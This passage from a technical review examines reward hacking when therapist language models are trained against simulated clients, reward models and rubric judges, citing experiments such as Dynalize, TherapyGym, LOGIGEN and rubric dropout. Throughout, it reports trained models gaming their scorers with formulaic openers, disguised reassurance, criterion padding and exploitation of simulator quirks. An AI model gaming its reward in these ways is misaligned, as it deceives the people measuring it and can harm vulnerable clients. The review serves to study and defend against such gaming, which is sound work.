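The most relevant evidence comes from simulated customers. Phan and colleagues kept one GPT-5.5 agent fixed and changed who played the customer. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its tasks with real people and in 82.4% to 84.4% with three leading commercial models. All three simulators were too easy by about 20 points, so their agreement with one another was not evidence that they were accurate. Two small models without assistant training were too difficult, and the agent's success rate with them fell to about 48%. Mixing the two kinds of model would give roughly the right average difficulty, but none of the simulated clients would behave like a person.

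Over-compliance is probably one such shared error, since all the leading models undergo the assistant training that contributes to it. Clients whose rules for changing their beliefs come from different sources may offer better protection. For example, a client that opens up according to patterns in real therapy won't necessarily soften at the reassurance that may end a CARS client's resistance.

Developers can measure how much the client models' errors overlap before training. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, out of all the cases in which at least one is wrong. It samples each model several times so that one unlucky answer doesn't decide the result.

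For therapy, clinicians could pick 100 poor replies and record which ones each client overrates. If two clients each overrate 40 and their errors are unrelated, they would both overrate about 16 of the same replies, or 25% of the 64 that at least one of them overrates. If they share 30, the overlap is 60% of 50, and the second client adds little protection. The replies should include some from a therapist model late in training, since those are the most likely to exploit a weakness.

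### What happened with reward-model ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tried the same idea with preference reward models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judgment and trained five smaller reward models on its choices. The five started from the same language model but used different random seeds. In some runs, the researchers deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the choices. They could then train a chatbot on the small models' scores and check whether the large model's score rose too.

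They compared the mean, the minimum and a version of the disagreement rule that subtracts a multiple of the variance instead of the standard deviation. Using the variance makes the penalty's relative size depend on the scale of the scores. In Abe's example, with a multiplier of 0.5, reassurance would score −443 on a scale of 100, while writing the same scores as fractions would give a near tie of 0.599 to 0.600.

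When the ensemble only had to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers, the minimum and the variance rule prevented exploitation, but the mean failed to when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance rule reduced exploitation but ended it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. Without an ensemble, the penalty had to be 20 times as large to end exploitation, and the chatbot improved much less. With noisy labels, disagreement among the five models grew about 2.5-fold during training on the mean but only about 20% under the variance rule. Growing disagreement among clients could therefore be a warning sign, although it would not reveal a weakness they all share.

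Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using mostly human preference data. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models, so that they could compare ensembles whose members shared a starting model with ensembles whose members did not. On a summarisation task, they used reward models to choose summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare these with the original model's summaries. The chosen summaries scored higher 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared a starting model, and 90% with one that did not. Several client personas played by one language model resemble the ensemble with a shared starting model.

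Even the more varied ensembles had shared weaknesses. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%. In the human data, only about 8% of answers were lists, among preferred and rejected answers alike. Summaries doubled in length under one ensemble, while under another that rewarded factual accuracy they became short and left out numbers. In each case, every member of the ensemble rewarded the habit. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training pushes a model towards outputs unlike those its scorers learned from, and the scorers can all make the same mistake on such outputs.

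The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that ensembles reduce exploitation, and the more pessimistic one checked for particular bad habits as well as overall scores. Later work focused on reducing the computation ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives each member only its own final layer on top of a shared network and uses the lowest of the members' scores. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), a comparison of such designs found that members resisted exploitation better when each also had its own small adjustments inside the network. Sharing a network therefore seems to reduce some of the variety that makes an ensemble useful.

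### Training with several simulated users

*One Cannot Stand for Everyone!* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes MUST, the closest match to training against several client models. MUST trained a restaurant-search dialogue system with four simulated users, some following handwritten rules and others learned from data, and picked one for each conversation. The system was rewarded for completing the user's task.

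A system trained on just one of the learned users succeeded in 99% of conversations with that user, but only 23% with a rule-based user and 34% with people. The best system trained on a single user succeeded with people 84% of the time, and the system trained on all four did so 92% of the time. Each figure comes from only 50 conversations, so the difference between these two systems is four conversations and could be due to chance. It is clearer that training on several users avoids the risk of choosing a single bad one.

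Liu and colleagues also tried choosing users adaptively, giving the system more practice with those it served worst. The hardest user took part in 45% of the conversations, and the system learned faster, but its success rate with people was the same 92%. In therapy training, a simulated client might be the hardest because it is unrealistic, in which case extra practice with it could do harm.

More recent work mostly builds variety into one simulated user. Phan and colleagues trained a simulated user on human conversations and 13 awkward behaviours, such as hiding what it is looking for or gradually changing its demands. An agent trained with it averaged 29.5 across nine other simulated users, compared with 26.1 for an agent trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports mixed results from training agents with users who leave out information. With one small model,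 this training raised scores on a retail benchmark by about 4 to 6 points, but the same comparison agent's scores varied by more than that across repeated tests, from 37.3 to 46.1. In another set of runs, the training lowered the score from 53.9 to 47.1 when users left nothing out.

No published study appears to have trained a therapist model against several client models and combined their scores. The restaurant result applies only partly to therapy, because a booking either meets the user's request or doesn't, while a client can report improvement even when the therapy hasn't helped.

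### The costs of an ensemble

Training against three client models takes about three times as many conversations as training against one if each client talks to the therapist model separately. For a run the size of TherapyGym's, that means nearly 54,000 conversations. Having one client talk to the therapist model and the other two only read and rate the transcripts would take much less compute. For ensembles of reward models, Coste and colleagues found little benefit from adding a fifth model to the first four.

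The stricter rules can also make a therapist model too cautious. Suppose a question about a painful memory scores 80 and 75 with two clients who are ready to discuss it and 30 with one who isn't, while bland sympathy scores 50, 50 and 45. The question has the higher mean, 62 to 48, but sympathy has the higher minimum, 45 to 30, and the higher mean minus one standard deviation, 46 to 39. Both stricter rules penalize a real difference between clients as if it were a sign of error. Coste and colleagues warn that using the minimum can reduce performance because it is so cautious, and Eisenstein and colleagues found it worse overall than the other rules they tried.

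A sensible compromise would be to use a strict rule only among client models that play the same person at the same point in therapy, because those models should agree. The developer could then average the results across different people, who may need different things.

When the therapist model can't tell what each client wants, averaging across clients can make it more likely to take everyone's side, even if only a minority want validation. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding clients who reward being challenged, but did not test this. In the earlier calculation, endorsing everyone increased the average reward once more than one client in seven wanted validation. If the new clients raised the average loss from 5 points to 15, the threshold would rise to one in three, above the 24.6% in RLVER's mix. The therapist model would still have to challenge clients often enough to discover that doing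 so earns more reward.

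## Adding judges and penalties during training

An ensemble can't correct a mistake that all its clients make, so a developer may want part of the reward to come from somewhere else. A transcript judge can score how skilful and safe a conversation was, and penalties can subtract reward when the therapist model shows a named bad habit. Added to a client-reported reward $r_{\text{client}}$, they give

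$$R = r_{\text{client}} + aJ - \sum_j \lambda_j h_j ,$$

where $J$ is the judge's score, $a$ is its weight, $h_j$ is 1 if the conversation shows habit $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda_j$ is the size of the penalty.

In Abe's case, reassurance lowered his belief by 50 points straight away and guided questioning lowered it by 25. A penalty of 30 points for telling a client that a belief is false would cut the reward for reassurance to 20, below the 25 for questioning. But the therapist model could then learn to write "Isn't it true that you're very capable?" This reassurance in the form of a question might escape the penalty, still lower the belief by 50 points, and get extra points from a judge that rewards questions. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) makes the general point that each component added to a reward gives the model something new to exploit.

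Neither the judge filter that Williams and colleagues tried nor the emotion classifier in *When Clients Stop Following* provides good evidence that a second signal prevents exploitation. Stronger evidence comes from two systems that reward only the score from a judge or a preference reward model, without the client's report. These systems show what such signals can do alone, but not whether adding them to a client-reported reward would prevent exploitation.

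### Rewarding skill and penalising unsafe replies

In TherapyGym, the judge fills in the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS), which supervisors use to assess CBT therapists. The scale rates 11 skills from 0 to 6, including setting an agenda, pacing the session and assigning homework. The judge also flags four safety failures: giving medical opinions or recommending medication, and failing to address a crisis, abuse or a severe difficulty in functioning. If $s_i$ is the rating for skill $i$ and $w_i$ its weight, the reward is

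$$R = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{s_i}{6} - \sum_{j=1}^{4} \lambda_j h_j .$$

To check the judge, Huang and colleagues had two licensed CBT practitioners rate 116 simulated conversations. The judge's ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.56 with theirs, close to the 0.58 between the two practitioners. Agreement was much weaker for some skills, such as agenda-setting (0.30).

Huang and colleagues left two skills, including guided discovery, out of the reward because the practitioners disagreed about them too often. This avoids training on noisy ratings, but it leaves the reward with no item for the central skill in Socratic questioning. In one conversation that the paper presents as an improvement, the trained model tells a client that they are catastrophising and assuming the worst without evidence. In other examples, it asks good open questions, such as what thought comes to mind when the client's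 body recoils.

The therapist model was Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Clinicians rated its conversations without knowing whether they came from before or after training. In the table, skill is scored from 0 to 1, and the safety figure is the average rate of the four failures.

| | Untrained | Trained | Trained without the safety penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill, rated by the judge | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
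| Skill, rated by clinicians | 0.10 | 0.60 | Not reported |
| Safety failures, by the judge | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Safety failures, by clinicians | 0.38 | 0.20 | Not reported |

Clinicians' ratings of the model's skill rose at least as much as the judge's, which is good evidence that the model had not merely found a trick that worked on Claude. But the model started from a very low level, scoring zero for homework before training. Its only instructions were to be a professional CBT therapist and to be colloquial and concise, so it may have assigned no homework because the instructions didn't mention it. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning what a CBT session should contain.

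The safety results are less certain. The rates for individual failures are all multiples of 0.1, which suggests about ten conversations per model. If so, the judge flagged five failures after training and the clinicians flagged eight, out of a possible 40. That difference is too small to show that the model had learned to look safer than it was. On the same assumption, the judge flagged 17 failures in the model trained without the penalty, compared with 15 before training. The rise from 15 to 17 could be chance, but the gap between 17 and five is strong evidence that the penalty helped. Training on the skill ratings alone evidently did not teach the model to respond to a client in danger.

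### How models exploit written criteria

Most of the evidence on exploiting rubrics (written scoring criteria) comes from medical and scientific questions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on answers scored by a single judge against a rubric. Three stronger judges then checked the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit. On medical questions, with the weak model GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

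The judge mistakenly gave credit in three ways, about equally often. It accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, treated something implied as if the answer had stated it, or gave credit for the right topic without checking the exact claim. A judge scoring with the CTRS could make the same mistakes. Full marks for an agenda require the therapist to agree on it with the client, set priorities and then follow it, but a judge might give high marks to a model that announces an agenda and ignores it.

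A better judge does not fix an incomplete rubric. In the medical run with the stronger training judge, the three reference judges preferred the trained model on 86% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78% when they compared answers without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and only 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content.

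The CTRS also mostly rewards things a therapist does, so a model could raise its score by fitting an agenda, a technique, a request for feedback and a homework task into every ten-turn conversation, whether or not the client was ready for them. TherapyGym's clinician ratings can't rule this out, because the clinicians used the same scale as the judge.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by removing a random share of the criteria from the reward at each training step. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time. Within a step, they removed the same criteria for every answer to a question so that the scores stayed comparable.

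Dropout reduced the decline but didn't stop it. On science questions, the score from a stronger judge fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points when half the criteria were removed at each step. Removing 30% to 50% worked best, and removing 60% of the medical criteria was slightly worse than removing none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated good answers from bad ones also did worse than leaving the weights unchanged, perhaps because it concentrated the reward on the criteria the model was learning to exploit. These results come from one run per condition.

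Dropout works less well when criteria overlap. If two criteria reward the same phrase and each is dropped independently half the time, both are gone only 25% of the time. Dropping them together as a block raises that to 50%, and Yang and colleagues found that doing so improved results further. In therapy, "does that make sense to you?" might earn credit for both feedback and collaboration, so those two criteria could be dropped together. Nobody appears to have tested this on a therapist model. The safety penalties should stay on at every step, because dropping one would leave some dangerous conversations unpunished.

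Developers can also work on the rubric and the judge before training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric first, which complements dropout. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a judge known biases to identify when exploitation begins. A therapy developer could give a judge a preference for reassurance and check whether the planned safeguards detect the model exploiting it.

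### Reward models for counselling

A preference reward model has to recognise good counselling, though it doesn't need written criteria. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 reward models and language-model judges with *PRMB*, a benchmark built from 118 CBT cases of six sessions each. The models had to pick out the counsellor's original reply from replies that a language model had written with a subtle fault, such as devaluing the client. Three licensed CBT practitioners checked 200 pairs and preferred the original in 86%, 92% and 94% of them.

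The top-ranked reward model chose the original reply 86% of the time against one faulty reply, but only 67% of the time against four. Zhou and colleagues conclude that tests on pairs of replies can overestimate a reward model's reliability. Some of the drop is expected, because a model that is right 86% of the time in each of four independent comparisons would get all four right only about 56% of the time. The lower figure still matters because training also compares several replies at once.

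Six of the better models were right in 86% of pairs when the fault was misconduct by the therapist, such as judging the client, but in 79% when it was a harmful effect of treatment, such as lost hope. A reward model with this weakness could teach a therapist model to be polite while missing slower harms. Telling a judge to reason step by step didn't reliably help. It lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy against four faulty replies from 63% to 58%, while supplying relevant CBT material raised it to 66%.

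None of the faulty replies came from a model trained to raise the reward model's score, so the benchmark can't show how reliable a reward model remains once a therapist model starts to exploit it.

### Penalties written during training

Dynalize is a method for finding a reward model's weaknesses while training is under way. Researchers at the company Sword Health and several academic institutions introduced it in October 2026, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They started with a model of 35 billion parameters that already had some clinical training, and a reward model based on clinical psychologists' preferences. Training works like this:

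1. The counselling model reads part of a real conversation and writes 16 possible next replies. Each step covers 32 conversations.
2. The reward model scores every reply.
3. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent replies, two from each of 16 conversations, and sees which scored above average for their conversation. It looks for bad habits in the high-scoring replies and writes penalties for them. A habit must appear in at least two conversations.
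4. A further check discards any proposal that duplicates an existing penalty. At most one new penalty joins the list each time.
5. A smaller language model checks each reply against the whole list. A penalty leaves the list when no reply triggers it.

The reward for reply $y$ to conversation $x$ at step $t$ is

$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5\sum_{j \in \mathcal{B}_t} h_j(x,y),$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the current list and $h_j$ is 1 if the reply shows habit $j$. A reply with three of the habits loses 1.5 points.

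The researchers measured quality with a separate benchmark, *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025). The model under test talks to 50 simulated patients, and a judge rates each conversation from 1 to 6 on clinical accuracy, ethical conduct, response to the patient, therapeutic relationship and communication problems typical of AI. None of the 12 leading models that Pombal and colleagues tested averaged 4 or higher.

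| Reward | Highest MindEval score | MindEval after 200 steps | Reward-model score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Reward model with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |

With the reward model alone, the reward kept rising while the MindEval score fell. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and more than 90% of replies had at least one of the habits that Dynalize later listed. In one conversation, a client said that irritation had taken over before they could pause. The model trained without penalties began with "Okay", summarised the client's week and offered three exercises for that morning's family brunch. The model trained with penalties asked what the client had done, said or felt as the irritation built up.

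About half of the improvement late in training came from MindEval's rating of AI-specific communication, which covers repetition and formulaic replies. Clinical accuracy improved least, by 0.19 points, so the penalties did more to fix the model's style than its clinical judgment. Stopping at the best checkpoint would also have avoided much of the loss, since the model trained without penalties had reached 3.69 before its score declined.

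MindEval is a useful outside check, but it can't replace measuring patients' outcomes. In its original validation, the judge and the average of four psychologists agreed in 67% of comparisons on which of two models had done better with the same patient. Pairs of psychologists agreed with each other in 53% to 76%. The Dynalize experiments used GLM 5.2 as both patient and judge, and also to write the penalties. Two other judges rated the same conversations and found similar or larger gains, so the result doesn't depend on using GLM 5.2 as the judge. But Sword Health developed the reward model, the benchmark and the method, and the paper reports no clinician ratings of the trained models.

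### A simulated patient and a retrained reward model

In the main experiment, the counselling model never had to continue a conversation after one of its own replies. The researchers therefore ran a version in which DeepSeek 4.1 Flash played the patient and the counselling model wrote up to four replies. A reward model that could see earlier replies might have marked down a fourth "Okay" in a row, but with the reward model alone, MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward increased, whereas they stayed high with penalties. Some of the same habits returned, including asking several questions at once.

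The reward for each conversation was the average of the reward model's scores for the counsellor's replies. The experiment shows that longer conversations don't prevent exploitation of a reward model. The simulated patient only supplied messages, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the patient's own report is the reward.

The researchers also tried to repair the reward model. They took about 15,000 pairs of replies from training, each matching a high-scoring reply that had none of the listed habits with a reply that had at least one. They added these to the original set of roughly 30,000 examples and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on test pairs rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they used it to train a counselling model, the MindEval score again rose and then fell, and most of the penalties that Dynalize discovered were new. They included penalties for curt goodbyes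 such as "Night." and for praising clients' remarks about themselves as "really useful". The curt replies may be a side effect of the repair, since many of the original penalties were for long-winded replies.

### What to penalise and how heavily

A penalty has to cost more than the habit earns. Suppose a habit raises the rest of the reward by $g$, and the judge flags it with probability $q$ when it is present and with probability $f$ when it is absent. The habit stops paying on average when

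$$\lambda > \frac{g}{q-f}.$$

Reassuring Abe earned 25 points more than questioning him. If the judge flagged 60% of flat reassurance and wrongly flagged 10% of good replies, the penalty would have to exceed 50 points for questioning to score higher. Good replies would then lose more than five points on average, and the model might stop offering any encouragement, so a more accurate judge is usually better than a heavier penalty.

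A developer should set the penalty for safety failures high enough that no amount of skill can make up for ignoring a crisis. Stylistic habits need a lighter penalty. Dynalize's penalty of 0.5 is fairly mild if the reward model's scores kept their original scale. On that scale, when two replies score 0.5 apart, a psychologist would prefer the higher-scoring one about 62% of the time, so one penalty can reverse a slight preference but not a strong one.

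Clinicians should approve the penalties before they take effect, because some of Dynalize's nearly forbid good practice. One penalizes disclaimers such as "tell me if this misses the mark", although Beck advises therapists to treat their ideas about a client as tentative. Another penalizes long explanations of why a technique works, although Huang and colleagues count explaining the reasons for a technique as a sign of skill. Other habits, such as starting with "Okay", are a problem only when they appear in too many replies. Penalizing every instance is crude, and a developer could instead remove the penalty once the habit is no more common than in human counsellors' transcripts.

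Timing also matters, because a penalty applied equally to every reply in a group cancels out when their advantages are calculated. If each reply has an independent 95% chance of showing a habit, all 16 replies in a Dynalize group will show it 44% of the time. In TherapyGym's groups of four, this rises to 81%. A habit that appears in almost every reply is therefore hard to train away, and returning to an earlier checkpoint may work better.

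Even a well-timed list covers only habits that already appear in the model's replies, and the Dynalize paper acknowledges that its method can't prevent exploitation before then. Rare targets are especially easy to miss. If 2% of clients are exploitable, as in one version of therapy-talk, a sample of 16 conversations has a 4% chance of including two of them. The model that writes the penalties would need an average of 25 readings, or 125 training steps, to get enough evidence to propose one. The list could also miss a common habit of wrongly taking clients' side, because it is hard to see in single replies.

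## Testing on simulated clients the model never trained with

Penalties work only on habits that someone has noticed. A held-out client, a simulated client used only for testing, can reveal exploitation before anyone knows what form it takes. A phrase that works because of the training client's quirks should raise scores more with that client than with the held-out client.

In 2005, Schatzmann and colleagues proposed training one dialogue system on each of several simulated users and then testing every system on all of them, according to *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2018). *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019) did this with six simulated users and six systems, running 200 conversations per pair. Each system usually scored highest with the simulated user it had trained on. The system with the best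 average across all six simulated users also did best with people. *ConvLab-3* (2022) tested systems on three simulators. One system did well only with the simulator it had trained on. Another, trained on a different simulator, did best with two of the three and only slightly worse with the third.

### Which clients to set aside

Testing on new client profiles alone is a weak test. It can show whether the therapist model has learned lines that suit only Abe, but not whether it has learned phrases that one language model overrates. A different language model has to play the held-out client to expose those phrases. RLVER, for example, tested on new scenarios but used DeepSeek-V3 as the client in both training and testing. A different author should also write the held-out client's instructions and its rules for changing beliefs. Otherwise a learned trigger, such as always offering PatientAct's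 client a change of subject, will keep working in the test.

The procedure is simple:

1. Before training, the developer divides the clients into a training set, a held-out set for choosing a checkpoint, and a final set that nobody uses until the end. Profiles generated from the same original case belong in the same set, so that near-copies of training clients don't end up in the test.
2. The developer decides in advance which checkpoints to save, for example one every 50 rounds.
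3. The untrained model and every checkpoint talk to both the training clients and the held-out clients, with the same turn limit and the same questions for the client at the end.
4. The developer plots the average score on each set against the number of training rounds.

The warning sign is a training score that keeps rising while the held-out score stalls or falls. Testing at only one point in training can mislead. *Not Every User Says It All* reports an exploratory comparison of two agents trained with different simulated users. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent scored higher than the other with the user it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, the order had reversed.

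If the held-out score falls, a few intermediate clients can help the developer find out why. One could use Abe's original instructions with a new language model. If the score falls with this client, that suggests the therapist model relied on quirks of the original language model. If it falls only with another author's clients, the therapist model may instead have relied on the rules in the instructions.

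### How LOGIGEN detected exploitation

The clearest example of the two curves separating comes from customer service. In *LOGIGEN*, an agent talks to a simulated customer and makes changes to a database, for example to a retail order. The agent succeeds only if the final database matches a target, so success can be checked without relying on the customer's opinion. The agent can still exploit the customer by learning to phrase questions so that they draw out extra hints or favourable answers.

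The researchers trained two agents from the same starting model, Qwen-32B, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer. They set the customer's sampling temperature to 0.1 for one agent and 1.0 for the other. During training, they tested both agents with DeepSeek-V3.2 and with GPT-4.1, which neither had trained with.

| Customer in training | Training reward | Tested with DeepSeek-V3.2 | Tested with GPT-4.1 |
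|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.1 | Rose faster and higher | Stayed high | On retail tasks, peaked around steps 600 to 700, then fell sharply |
| Temperature 1.0 | Lower | Stayed stable | Held steady or improved, and ended higher |

A developer who tested only with DeepSeek-V3.2 would have preferred the first agent and kept training it. GPT-4.1 was the same customer at every step, so its difficulty as a customer can't explain the fall. The database check also shows that the agent really had become worse at completing tasks with that customer.

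The cause is less certain. *LOGIGEN* calls it "user-simulator hacking", but the curves would look much the same if the agent had only overfitted to one style of speech. The experiment also covers only one agent model and one unfamiliar customer. The paper's main result, a success rate of 79.5%, comes from tests with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, so it doesn't measure how the final agent does with an unfamiliar one.

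The outcome of therapy can't be checked against a database. If a held-out version of Abe reports a large drop in his belief, the only evidence is his own report, and he may be as easily reassured as the Abe used in training. A falling held-out score is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than a rising score is of good therapy.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Suppose a developer saves three checkpoints and gets these invented scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

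| Checkpoint | Training clients | Held-out clients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The developer should choose the second checkpoint because it has the highest held-out score. Choosing by training score would select the third, and choosing by the smallest gap between the two scores would select the first, which does worse than the second with both training and held-out clients. From the first checkpoint to the second, the training score rose by 0.30 and the held-out score by 0.17, so some of the improvement was already specific to the training clients, but the model was still getting better with others. After the second checkpoint, only the training score improved.

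A developer should also check that the fall from 0.55 to 0.45 isn't due to chance. When Huang and colleagues tested their trained therapist model with one unfamiliar client, the model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.14 between conversations. At that standard deviation, with 20 conversations per checkpoint, the difference between two checkpoints' mean scores has a standard error of about 0.044, so a fall of 0.10 is a little over two standard errors. Eighty conversations per checkpoint would halve the standard error. Testing every checkpoint with the same clients also helps, because differences between clients largely cancel out.

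The chosen checkpoint's score of 0.55 is probably too high as an estimate of how well it will do with new clients. The developer picked it because it was the highest, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be one that luck has raised. If $K$ checkpoints are equally good, with true score $h$ and independent measurement errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected value of the best score is

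$$E\big[\max_k \hat h_k\big] = h + m_K\,\sigma,$$

where $m_K$ is about 0.85 for three checkpoints and 1.54 for ten. Twenty conversations with the variation above give a $\sigma$ of 0.031, so the best of ten equally good checkpoints would look about 0.05 better than it is.

More conversations reduce this error, but the highest-scoring checkpoint may still be one that happens to suit these particular held-out clients, perhaps because it exploits a weakness of theirs. This problem grows if the developer adjusts the penalties and retrains after each look at the held-out curve, because the held-out results then influence training too.

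The final estimate should therefore come from the third set of clients, which the developer has not used for any decision. The developer runs the chosen checkpoint on this set once and reports the score, even if it is only 0.50. If the developer retrains because the score is disappointing, the third set has been used to make a decision, and the next estimate will need new clients.

### When the new client is simply harder

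A model may score lower with held-out clients because they are harder, even if it hasn't learned to exploit the training clients. The customer-service agent that Phan and colleagues tested did better with customers played by leading commercial models than with human customers, though nobody had trained it on any of them. Testing the untrained model on both the training and held-out clients shows how much they differ in difficulty, because it has had no chance to exploit the training clients.

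*Not Every User Says It All* tested agents on a simulated customer and on a harder version of it, in which each sentence of the customer's replies had a 40% chance of being replaced with "[inaudible]". A trained agent's success rate fell from 53.9% with the normal customer to 41.2% with the harder one. The untrained agent's rate fell slightly more, from 46.7% to 32.0%, so training had helped at least as much with the harder customer. Without the untrained agent's results, the trained agent's drop might have looked like overfitting to the normal customer.

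Let $T_0$ and $H_0$ be the untrained model's scores on the training and held-out clients, and $T_k$ and $H_k$ the scores at checkpoint $k$. The part of the gain that is specific to the training clients is then

$$D_k = (T_k - T_0) - (H_k - H_0).$$

Suh and colleagues tested their trained writing assistants on a simulated user they hadn't trained with, a language model fine-tuned on people's messages to chatbots. Those messages came from a different period, and were sent to different chatbots, than the messages used to create the training users. Scores are out of 100.

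| Assistant | With the role-player | With the held-out user | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 61.1 | 7.4 |
| Trained with the role-player | 88.5 | 73.0 | 15.5 |
| Trained with a fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.8 | 5.9 |

The assistant trained with the role-player scored 15.5 points lower with the held-out user than with the role-player. The gap was already 7.4 points before training, so $D$ is 8.1 points, or about two-fifths of the assistant's 20-point gain. The assistant trained with a fine-tuned user gained over 20 points with both of these users, although it had not trained with either.

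The length of the test conversations also matters. When the simulated user was a fine-tuned model, an assistant trained on role-play fell further behind the better assistant as the conversation went on. When the simulated user was a role-playing model, the gap stayed about the same at every length. A therapist model intended for long sessions therefore needs long test conversations, because a short test could miss most of the problem.

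Subtracting the untrained model's scores assumes that a one-point gain means the same with both sets of clients, which may not be true if one set's scores start near the top of the scale. A strong general-purpose model that has trained with neither set provides a second reference point. If its gain over the untrained model is also much smaller with the held-out clients than with the training clients, the held-out clients' scale is probably compressed, and part of $D$ isn't exploitation.

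### Results with unfamiliar users

In MIMESIS, Phan and colleagues tested their agents with nine user models that none of the agents had trained with, across eight task environments, three of which were also new to the agents. Training with their own simulated user gave better results than training with GPT-5.5. They also added a coaching model, which turned the simulated user's private thoughts and reactions into notes on how each reply could have been better. This raised the average by about another 1.5 points.

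The consistency of these results is more persuasive than the averages. The agent trained with the paper's simulated user scored higher than the one trained with GPT-5.5 with all nine test users, by 1.5 to 4.6 points. Its average advantage was 3.4 points both with the five leading general-purpose models and with the four purpose-built simulators, so the benefit wasn't confined to users similar to the one it had trained with. The comparison shows which training method transfers better, but it doesn't show how much of each agent's training gain was lost with unfamiliar users, because it includes neither an untrained agent nor scores with the training users.

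The closest test in therapy does include the untrained model. Huang and colleagues trained their therapist model with Gemma3-4B as the client, then tested it with two other patient simulators, Consistent MI and SimPatient, for 20 conversations each. The table gives the judge's average rating across all 11 CBT skills, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first row comes from a separate comparison that used new profiles of the same kind as those in training.

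| Client | Untrained | Trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New profiles of the training kind | 0.203 | 0.611 | 0.41 |
| Consistent MI | 0.193 | 0.585 | 0.39 |
| SimPatient | 0.161 | 0.620 | 0.46 |

The model improved about as much with unfamiliar clients as with familiar ones, so there is no sign that it had learned something that worked only on Gemma3-4B. The average rate of safety failures also fell, from 8.8% to zero with Consistent MI and from 16.3% to 3.8% with SimPatient.

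Guided discovery also improved, although Huang and colleagues had left it out of the reward. The judge's rating for it rose from 0.09 to 0.71 with one client and from 0.04 to 0.73 with the other. This is encouraging, but the practitioners disagreed about this skill, so the judge's rating of it is hard to trust.

Huang and colleagues compared only the untrained and final models, so the test doesn't show whether an earlier checkpoint would have done better. A more important limit is that the reward came from a judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and not from the simulated client. Claude also scored the test conversations, so a habit that it overrates would have raised every score in the table. Two other judges also preferred the trained model, but they rated a separate set of conversations.

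### Changing the scorer as well as the client

A model can learn to exploit whatever scores it, so testing it with an unfamiliar scorer is as useful as testing it with an unfamiliar client. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, scored how closely replies matched what a person had said next. The model being trained learned to write at great length, repeat details of the conversation, ask needless questions and offer several alternative replies in parentheses. When the researchers blocked the simpler tricks and added a measure of length to the reward, other tricks appeared.

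All of them worked less well on a stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.5, though the paper doesn't give the size of the drop. The two judges had agreed fairly well on ordinary replies, with correlations above 0.5 on the qualities that training rewarded. Despite this moderate agreement before training, they didn't share every weakness, so a second scorer can reveal exploitation that the first one rewards. This finding concerns judges, but the same should be true of clients who rate their own sessions.

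Suh and colleagues tested an assistant trained on role-play with a held-out simulated user, but the two judges that had given the training reward also scored these conversations. The assistant gained nearly 12 points, yet people preferred it to the untrained assistant only half the time. When other judges scored replies to real user requests, it beat the untrained assistant only 55.4% of the time. Some of the 12 points may therefore have come from learning what the original two judges score highly. All the simulated users were versions of Qwen2.5-14B, so they may also have shared weaknesses.

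Developers who use a transcript judge can have a model from another company rescore the test. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) did this with a GPT model after a Gemini model had scored the test first. With a client-reported reward, a held-out client is already a new scorer. But held-out clients can only expose exploitation that depends on something they don't share with the training clients. Since language models share many errors, the held-out Abe may be just as easily reassured, in which case both curves rise together and $D$ stays near zero.

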